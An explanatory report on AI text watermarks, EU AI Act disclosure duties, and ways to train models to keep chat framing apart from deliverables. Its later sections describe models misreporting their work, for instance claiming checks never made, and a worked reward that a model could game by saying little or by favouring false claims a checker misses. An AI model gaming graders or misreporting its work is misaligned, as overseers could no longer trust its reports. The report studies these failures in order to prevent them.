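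A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens would often fit. For example, both "overcast" and "grey" could reasonably follow "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number determines the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choices look just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether they fit the pattern it produces.

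Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens according to their usual probabilities and scores each one with the key. The candidates then go through a small tournament in which the higher score wins each round, and the model writes the winner. A watermarked text therefore contains more high-scoring tokens than expected by chance.

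A simplified example shows why watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. Suppose each token scores 0 or 1, and that on average half the tokens in ordinary text score 1, compared with 62.5 percent in watermarked text. In 200 tokens, ordinary text averages 100 ones and watermarked text averages 125. Fewer than one ordinary text in 3,000 would reach 125 by chance. In 40 tokens, the averages are 20 and 25, and about one ordinary text in 13 would reach 25, so a detector that flagged texts at that score would often flag human writing.

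Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, described Claude's watermark as favoring a secret group of words, as some other watermarks do. According to the explanation Anthropic published the next day, the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, so Claude does not develop a general preference for "overcast" over "grey". Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked replies and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

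The watermark works only where the model has a choice of words. When the model writes the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, it has no choice about "Mathematica", so that word can't carry a signal. A market summary full of company names and sales figures probably carries a weaker signal than an essay of the same length. Code also carries a weaker signal because much of it has to be exact, though comments allow more freedom. Deleting the comments could therefore remove much of the watermark as well as the explanations.

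OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words, about the length of a one-page summary). Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and detection fell to 17 percent when a quarter of the words changed. An analyst who rewrites a summary in her own style may therefore erase the watermark without meaning to.

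OpenAI measured these rates at a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a university that tested 1,000 essays students had written themselves could expect to flag about 10, so a positive result alone is a poor basis for an accusation.

Translation can add or remove a watermark. When Claude translates a person's text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries Claude's watermark even though the ideas are the person's. If someone translates Claude's text with another program, the watermark may disappear.

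Few people can check for these watermarks, so the director probably can't test the summary himself. In October 2026, OpenAI offered its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations. Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output.

Supported Claude models watermark all the text they generate, including the greeting and the caveat, so the watermark doesn't distinguish the conversational framing from the deliverable either. If part of the chat ends up in a report, the detector has no separate signal for it.

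### Marking one passage

None of these marks reliably shows a reader which sentences came from an AI system. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A detector could test each paragraph separately, but each test would be based on fewer words.

A visible label can mark any passage, for example with the sentence "Claude drafted this section." It is also the easiest mark to delete.

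Other tools record the writing as it happens. Grammarly's Authorship feature sorts the text in a document into typed, pasted and AI-generated passages. InkSync highlighted the AI-written parts of an email for a reviewer. These records can show where a single sentence came from, which is far too short for a watermark. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer on her phone and types it into the document may appear to have written it.

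| Mark | After copying as plain text | After paraphrasing or editing | Can it cover one passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credential in a file | It stays with the original file | It no longer matches unless the editing program makes a new record | It can describe an edit, but it belongs to the whole file |
| Content Credential in invisible characters | It may survive if the person copies the whole text | It no longer matches | It normally covers the whole text |
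| Statistical watermark | It survives | It weakens, and a complete rewrite removes it | Only if the passage is long enough |
| Visible label | It survives if the person copies it | It survives until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Record of the writing process | It usually stays with the writing tool | It includes edits made in that tool | Yes |

### Three duties under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act includes one duty that applies to the conversation with an AI system and two that can still apply after the text leaves it. AI companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. They must also mark the system's output in a form that software can detect. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must tell readers that it is AI-generated.

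All three duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. A July amendment changed parts of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to meet the duty to mark output, while newer systems had to comply immediately (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That extension has now expired. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies don't have to mark content already in circulation before August 2, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

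The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on July 20, but the guidelines apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for translations into every EU language.

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded differently. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. The watermark covers some models released before August, though on several of these it may be unreliable if a developer changes the randomness settings. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks of October 5. Developers in any country can turn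 on watermarking for some of its models.

### Exceptions for editing and human review

AI companies don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. Stan objects that Claude's watermark covers proofreading anyway, because Anthropic applies it at the model level. But if Claude changes six commas and a verb in someone's email, the detector will probably find nothing, because almost every word is still the writer's.

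Under a separate exception, publishers don't have to disclose AI-generated text if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the guidelines require a substantive review, and that a material change by an AI system after sign-off cancels the exception. If a European newspaper published an article with a chatbot's closing offer still at the end, that would be evidence that the review had been cursory.

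Much AI-generated text falls outside the duty to tell readers. As Stan points out, AI-written novels and marketing copy need no label. The canned-coffee summary doesn't need one either, because the analyst sends it to one director rather than publishing it. If her company published the summary to inform a public debate, the duty might apply, since the guidelines' broad interpretation of the public interest includes financial developments.

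### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show how they comply with Article 50, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Anthropic put the number of signatories at around 190 in August.

The Code requires only an invisible watermark for what it calls free-form text, such as a reply in a chat. For what it calls containerized text, which is text in a file format such as Word, PDF or HTML, it generally requires a signed record as well as the watermark. The Code makes this distinction because free-form text "cannot transport metadata", a problem that C2PA's invisible characters are meant to solve.

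If the assistant exports the analyst's summary as a Word file, a company following the Code should include a signed record. If she copies the same words into her own Word document, only the watermark goes with them. The Code doesn't require a watermark in text shorter than 200 tokens, such as a four-line email, where it would be hard to detect anyway. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major AI companies.

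The companies must test their marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. They must also offer free detection tools, but the Code lets them limit tests for text watermarks to verified experts until better methods exist. By February 2, 2027, they must make their detectors easier to use together. One option is to include a public signal in the content that shows which company's detector to try, so a fact-checker wouldn't have to test the same page with each one.

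The Code also sets out how publishers should label text when no exception applies. The label must prominently include the letters "AI" and appear somewhere obvious, such as above the text or near the headline. Publishers may limit the label to the part that an AI system wrote or changed. The Commission supplies icons that distinguish "generated" from "modified" content. In user tests across several EU countries, icons with an explicit word were clearer and easier to notice. The tests also covered trust and perceived authenticity, but the Code includes no results on whether readers caught more errors.

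The Code encourages, but does not require, AI companies to offer a control that adds a visible label when the system generates the text. The analyst could then label the summary in the chat before copying it, instead of having to remember to do so later.

### China and California

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect in September 2025, deal with copying more directly. They require chatbots and writing tools to label text visibly, for example at the beginning or end, and to add hidden labels to file metadata. When a service lets users download, copy or export its output, it must ensure that the file includes the visible label. Users can ask for a version without that label, but the service must first make their own labeling duties clear and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

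California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of AI-generated images, video and audio to put hidden marks in that content and offer free detection tools. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to August 2, 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't require a mark on the canned-coffee summary.

### Doubts, reasons and slant

According to the Code, its labels inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. A detector could show the director that Claude had probably worked on the summary, but the result would be the same whether or not the survey behind the 8 percent existed. It also couldn't show him why the assistant kept the part on competitors short. A summary that omits the strongest competitor can carry as strong a watermark as a fair one. Even a visible "AI-generated" label may do little to counter slant, since such labels barely changed how much messages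 shifted people's opinions.

The Code encourages companies to put more in the signed record, including the name of the AI system, the provider and the time. For edited content, they can also record what kind of change the system made. These details would help someone trace the summary to its source, but they don't include the assistant's caveats.

A signed record could in principle hold caveats, because C2PA's assertions are statements about a file. A company could add an assertion that the assistant had not found the survey. Few people would open the record, and it would be lost if the analyst pasted the text elsewhere. The caveat would be more useful to another program. If the director asked his own assistant to condense the report, that assistant could read the caveat from the file and put it next to the 8 percent figure in the new version.

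## How can a model be trained to keep the two apart?

Developers can train a model to put most deliverables in a separate place, and software can force a reply into labeled fields. Neither method ensures that each sentence goes in the right place or that the chat describes the work accurately. OpenAI's canvas is the best-documented early case. In 2024 the company published figures on how well the model chose when to open the canvas window, but not on how often stray conversation got into the document.

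### Four decisions in one reply

When the analyst asks for a one-page summary of the canned-coffee market, the model first has to decide whether the request needs a separate document. The summary does, but an answer to a question about what "retail sales" includes would not. The model then has to decide where the summary starts and stops, so that "Would you like a version with charts?" doesn't become the last line of the page. It also has to decide which part should contain the caveat about the 8 percent. Finally, the two parts have to agree, so if the chat describes the passage on competitors as short, that passage should be short.

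A model can get any of these right and still fail at the others. It might open a panel at the right moment and start the document with "Happy to help", or write a clean page and claim in the chat to have checked figures it never looked up. A grader needs different information to catch each error:

| Decision | Typical error | What a grader has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to separate | A recipe question opens a document window | The request |
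| Where the boundary falls | The closing offer is inside the document | The whole reply, with its divisions |
| What belongs on each side | The caveat is only in the chat | The reply, and who will read each part |
| Whether the sides agree | The chat claims a check that never happened | The reply and a record of the work |

The boundary between conversation and work can be hard to draw even in a reply that OpenAI approves. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a tweet announcing 40 percent off baked goods for Mother's Day. The approved reply offers three tweets, each on the same line as its own introduction, such as "If you're looking for something a little cheeky". A person can see that the tweet starts after the colon, but software would need the model to mark that point. The user then asks for a mention of free shipping without choosing among the three, and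 the approved reply is a single finished tweet with no introduction. The earlier introductions helped the user compare the options, but an introduction to a single tweet would have been in the way.

### How OpenAI trained the canvas model

OpenAI trained GPT-4o for canvas on synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model. One technique was distillation, which here meant training GPT-4o on the outputs of another model, o1-preview. According to OpenAI, this let the team work quickly and without human-generated data. The training covered opening a canvas, writing different kinds of content, editing particular passages, rewriting whole documents and commenting on them. The team tracked progress with more than 20 automated tests.

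OpenAI describes deciding when to open a canvas as a key challenge. Its trained model chose correctly on 83 percent of writing tasks and 94 percent of coding tasks. OpenAI compared it with a version of GPT-4o that had written instructions but no training for this choice. OpenAI cautioned that this baseline's results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, and that a different prompt might have failed in a different way.

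OpenAI doesn't make it entirely clear what the 83 percent measures. It presents the figure both as the result of favoring "correct triggers" and as a score for the decision boundary. The first description suggests that the figure counts only requests that needed a canvas, while the second could also include requests that did not.

The team let the model open more unnecessary canvases for writing so that it would miss fewer requests that needed one. But for code, the team biased the model against opening a canvas to avoid disrupting its heaviest users.

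Those choices make sense if the two mistakes have different costs. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that a request needs a canvas, M the cost of failing to open one that the user needed, and N the cost of opening one for nothing. Opening is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N, which is the same as p > N / (M + N).

If a missed canvas is twice as annoying as a needless one, the model should open a canvas whenever p, the probability that the request needs one, is above one third. If a needless canvas is three times as annoying as a missed one, the model should open one only when p is above three quarters. A request with an even chance of needing a canvas would get one in the first case but not in the second. OpenAI did not publish figures like these, but its choices go in the direction the formula implies.

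Once a canvas was open, the model had to choose between changing one passage and rewriting everything. OpenAI trained it to edit only the selected text when the user had selected some, and otherwise to favor a rewrite. On targeted edits, the trained model did 18 percent better than the version given only instructions. A full rewrite also gives the model another chance to drop a caveat, such as a sentence about the missing survey that the analyst has already approved. An edit to another paragraph leaves that sentence unchanged.

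Comments were harder to score automatically, so OpenAI had people judge them. The trained model's comments were 30 percent better in accuracy and 16 percent better in quality than those of the version with instructions. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these gains, or the 18 percent for edits, are percentage points or relative improvements.

A margin comment is framing attached to a particular part of the deliverable, so its accuracy partly affects whether the framing and the deliverable agree. But these comments suggested improvements to a text rather than reporting what the model had done, and coding agents often make mistakes in such reports.

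### The phase label

Agents that use tools write several messages during one task, and the application has to identify which one completes it. OpenAI's API, which developers use to run its models in their own software, has a field for this called "phase". The API reference page *Compact a response* defines its two values, "commentary" for intermediate messages and "final_answer" for the final answer. The field applies only to the assistant's messages.

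Suppose the analyst's company has built a research tool on this API. The model writes "I'll look for the growth figures first" and labels it as commentary. It then searches the web, writes the summary and labels that as the final answer. When the analyst asks a follow-up question, the company's software may send the earlier messages back to the model as context. If the software drops the labels, the model receives the commentary and the summary as the same kind of message.

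OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* warns that if the labels on earlier messages are dropped, models may treat preambles, the short updates they write before using a tool, as final answers, which can make an agent stop early. OpenAI tells developers to preserve the labels for models "like gpt-5.3-codex and beyond" because dropping them can degrade performance, though it doesn't say by how much. This is probably because the models learned from labeled conversations, and without labels the history looks as if announcing a plan was enough to finish the task.

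Developers can avoid the problem by letting OpenAI's servers keep track of the conversation instead of sending the messages back themselves. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* repeats the advice for developers who do send them back. *Using GPT-6* has no separate advice on the label, although the wording in the API reference would cover newer models.

The label records whether a message comes during the work or at the end of it, not whether it is framing or deliverable. In the GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI's sample instructions for a customer service agent require a final answer with "completed_actions, customer_message, and blockers". All three are part of the final answer, but only the message is for the customer. The other two are for the business and list what the agent did and what is still in the way.

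The canned-coffee task could produce all four combinations:

| | Framing | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeled as commentary** | "I'll look for the growth figures first." | A draft paragraph on Germany, posted while the search continues |
| **Labeled as the final answer** | "I could not find the survey behind the 8 percent." | The one-page summary |

If the company's software created a Word file from everything labeled as the final answer, the file would include the remark about the survey and any closing offer along with the summary. The developer would need to divide the final answer further, for example into one field for the document and another for notes to the analyst.

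### Rules for output that someone will use directly

Before developers can train a model to separate conversation from work, they need a standard for good replies. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bases its rule on whether a person or a program will receive the output. The assistant should assume it is talking with a person unless the request shows that a program will use the reply, for example by specifying a data format or asking for "just the code, with no formatting". It may ask a person clarifying questions, check whether the problem is solved and put code in a marked block. If a program will use the reply, the assistant should output exactly what the request specifies and go ahead even if the request is somewhat ambiguous.

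In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a basic web form "with no markdown formatting". OpenAI treats a reply that starts with "Sure!" as a violation, because the word could end up in a code file. If the developer leaves out the phrase about formatting, OpenAI prefers the reply with "Sure!".

A pair of examples about faulty code shows a possible drawback of this rule. The user wants type labels added to a function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts from zero, so it wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers. In the version meant for a program, the approved reply adds the labels and changes 0 to 0.0 to match them, but neither fixes nor mentions the bug. In the version meant for a person, the approved code is the same, but a note underneath explains the possible bug and suggests a fix.

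OpenAI's rule keeps the deliverable faithful to the request in both cases. But the developer who asked for only the modified code gets no warning, and neither does anyone who later runs the function. The model could have put the warning in a code comment, much as OpenAI's approved JavaScript translation opens with a comment about Node.js, but it is debatable whether adding one would break the developer's instruction.

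OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed some outdated guidance for older models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* then announced the current version, dated October 29, 2026, which organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of the style rules. The 2025 examples are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI separated conversation from work at the time, but the same wording may no longer apply.

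The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding where to put a caveat that both the analyst and her director need is one such case.

Anthropic's written standard for Claude is a constitution published in January 2026. Anthropic's summary of it includes honesty as part of being "broadly ethical". The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so persuasive writing, brainstorming and arguing a side on request don't count as lying.

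Under that rule, Claude can write a one-sided essay arguing for the three-story building limit without being dishonest, whether or not it adds a caveat. The caveat is for later readers, so if the user plans to publish the essay as a neutral briefing, a note in the chat is not enough. If Claude says in the chat that the argument is well supported, that is a sincere claim, so the honesty rules apply to it.

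Models don't always follow written rules. OpenAI tested several models against the whole Model Spec and reported compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover everything from safety to tone, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at separating a document from the chat.

### Examples, rewards for format, and constrained decoding

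Supervised training is the most direct method. Developers collect requests and good replies in which the beginning and end of the deliverable are marked, and the model learns to produce the text and the marks. The most useful examples are probably pairs that differ in one detail, such as the web form request with and without "no markdown formatting". A model trained only on requests for documents would learn to start a document in every reply.

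The model also learns any mistakes in its training examples. If the stronger model that wrote them tended to leave caveats in the chat, the new model would pick up that habit, and a test that only checks whether a document opens would not detect it.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Part of the score can be for format, given by a simple program that checks that a reply contains exactly one deliverable with a proper start and end. DeepSeek used a format reward to make R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025, put its reasoning between tags. It also rewarded correct answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the format reward. The reasoning inside the tags was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. A format reward makes a model mark where the deliverable starts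 and ends, but a reply can get the full format score even if there is a greeting and a closing offer between those markers.

Constrained decoding can enforce a format even if the model hasn't learned it. The developer supplies a formal description of the permitted output, such as a list of fields. Before the model writes each token, software rules out any token that couldn't lead to a valid result, and the model chooses from the rest. If the description requires a field called "document" at the start, the model can't begin with "Sure!"

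OpenAI calls its version for data fields Structured Outputs, and in its GPT-5.5 guide recommends using it instead of describing the format in the prompt. When OpenAI launched the feature in August 2024, it reported that training alone brought a version of GPT-4o to 93 percent on a test of complicated formats, and that adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100 percent. With GPT-5.4, developers can also supply a grammar for the text the model sends to a tool, so that a database query, for example, is always valid in form.

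That 100 percent applies only to the format. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the summary has its own field, but it can't keep a closing offer such as "Would you like a version with charts?" out of that field, because the field accepts any text.

A strict format can also leave the model no place to say something important. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user demands a yes-or-no answer about whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. The approved reply breaks the format to decline, because either word could reveal private information. When software enforces the format, the model can't break it. A developer who requires a single "document" field should add another for reporting problems. Otherwise, the model may have to write something that looks like a finished summary even when it found no usable data.

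Written instructions are the easiest method to use, and they work alongside the others. OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-5.4 tell the model to return only the requested sections and to apply each length limit only to its intended section. The second rule is useful because a 400-word limit on the summary shouldn't make the model cut its remark about the survey.

Settings and instructions can also affect both parts at once. In GPT-5.4, a lower "verbosity" setting produces shorter code with little commentary, so a developer who wants less chat may also lose comments that a later programmer needs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggests an instruction against "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows" and compliance checklists based on hypothetical risks. A model could apply this instruction too broadly and leave out a warning about the missing survey, which is a real problem, because the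 analyst never asked for one.

### Grading each part separately

If one grader gives the whole reply a single score, a confident message in the chat can raise the score of a weak document. The previous research on work reports found that AI judges are susceptible to confident closing messages from agents. Separate grading removes some of this influence. One grader sees only the deliverable, as the director would, and scores it against the request. Another compares the chat with the deliverable and with a record of the work, such as which pages the model opened.

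Separate scores can also make the training more precise. With a single score, reinforcement learning usually makes every sentence of a successful reply more likely, including a false claim at the end of an otherwise excellent one. With two scores, the developer can use the first to adjust the document and the second to adjust the chat. But the scores can't be fully independent, because when the chat and the document disagree, the error may be in either. If the model writes in the chat that the report covers 12 countries but it covers only 11, the model could correct the message or add the missing country, and the right fix depends on what the user requested.

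Developers could also train the model to describe a document after writing it rather than before. A model writes from start to finish, so a description that comes first is a plan, and a sentence such as "I put the growth figures first" may turn out to be wrong. If the description comes afterward, the model can refer to the finished text, though it could still misdescribe it.

A model can learn to exploit an automated grader's mistakes. The checker built by Yang and colleagues missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. If developers used it to assign rewards, the model could gradually shift toward the kinds of false claim that the checker misses. Developers would need to have people examine a sample of replies throughout training and keep some test cases that the automated grader never scores.

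### Counting the errors in 1,000 requests

Invented numbers can show how to measure separation. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests, and people have agreed beforehand that 300 of them need a separate deliverable. The model gives these results:

| | Model separates | Model keeps everything in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 300 requests that need a separate deliverable | 255 | 45 missed |
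| 700 requests that don't | 35 needless blocks | 665 |

The model made the right choice in 920 cases, or 92 percent. A model that never separated anything would score 70 percent, so the two error rates are more informative than overall accuracy. This model failed to create a separate deliverable for 15 percent of the requests that needed one, and it created one for 5 percent of those that did not.

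The developer then checks the 255 correct separations for leakage. In 18 of them, the deliverable contains some framing. In 12, something that belongs in the deliverable is only in the chat. Three replies have both problems, so 27 (10.6 percent) leak in at least one direction.

A developer could lower that rate without making the model any better at separating conversation from deliverables. Suppose the model separated the two in only the 150 easiest requests and leaked in 6 of them. Leakage would fall to 4 percent, but clean deliverables would fall from 228 to 144. A better main measure is the share of all 300 requests that end in a clean deliverable, which would drop from 76 to 48 percent.

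The chat then needs to be checked against the work. If it misdescribes the work in 24 of the 228 clean replies, 204 remain, so the model made all four decisions correctly for 68 percent of the 300 requests that needed a separate deliverable. A test of 300 requests is also fairly small. The margin of error on the 76 percent of replies that were clean is about 5 percentage points, so a rival model with 79 percent might not be better.

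The graders need a careful definition of leakage. If they count any sentence about sources or uncertainty as framing, they will mark the caveat about the 8 percent as an error when it appears in the summary, where the director needs it. They should ask whether a later reader would need the sentence. By that test, the caveat belongs in the document, and "I kept the part on competitors short, as you asked" is leakage. The director might well need to know, though, that the coverage of competitors is thin.

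### A reward, and how a model could game it

A developer could combine these measures in a single reward. For this example, let Q be the quality of the deliverable from 0 to 1, A the share of claims in the chat that are accurate, and L the number of leaks:

R = 0.6Q + 0.4A − 0.3L

The weights are arbitrary. Suppose the model writes a good summary of the coffee market (Q = 0.8) and makes four claims about it in the chat, three of them accurate (A = 0.75). It also leaves its closing offer in the document (L = 1). The reward is 0.48 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.48. If the model removes the offer, the reward rises to 0.78, as intended.

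But the model could do better by writing only "Here is the summary." That claim is accurate, so A is 1 and the reward is 0.88. This response omits the false claim, but also the three true ones, which may include the admission that the model could not find the survey. Four accurate claims would earn no more than 0.88. Since every extra claim risks an error and none can raise the score, training would push the model toward saying as little as possible.

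To prevent this, the developer could also reward completeness. Let C be the share of important facts about the work that the reply includes, and replace A with the harmonic mean of A and C, 2AC / (A + C), which is low whenever either one is low. Suppose the important facts are that the survey is missing and that the page has one sentence on the largest competitor. If the reply with four claims includes both, C is 1, the combined value is 0.86 and the reward is 0.82. The reply that consists only of "Here is the summary" includes neither, so the combined value is 0 and the reward falls to 0.48.

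The model should earn credit for a fact only if it puts the fact where the person who needs it will see it. The caveat about the survey would earn credit in the summary, which both the analyst and her director read. Without this condition, the model could put every caveat in the chat, which would avoid any risk of a leakage penalty but leave the director as uninformed as before.

The list of important facts can't come from the model, because a model that didn't mention the missing survey would leave it off the list too. Software could supply part of the list from logs, such as sources the model never opened or figures without a link. People would have to add omissions that the logs don't record, such as a competitor the model never looked for.
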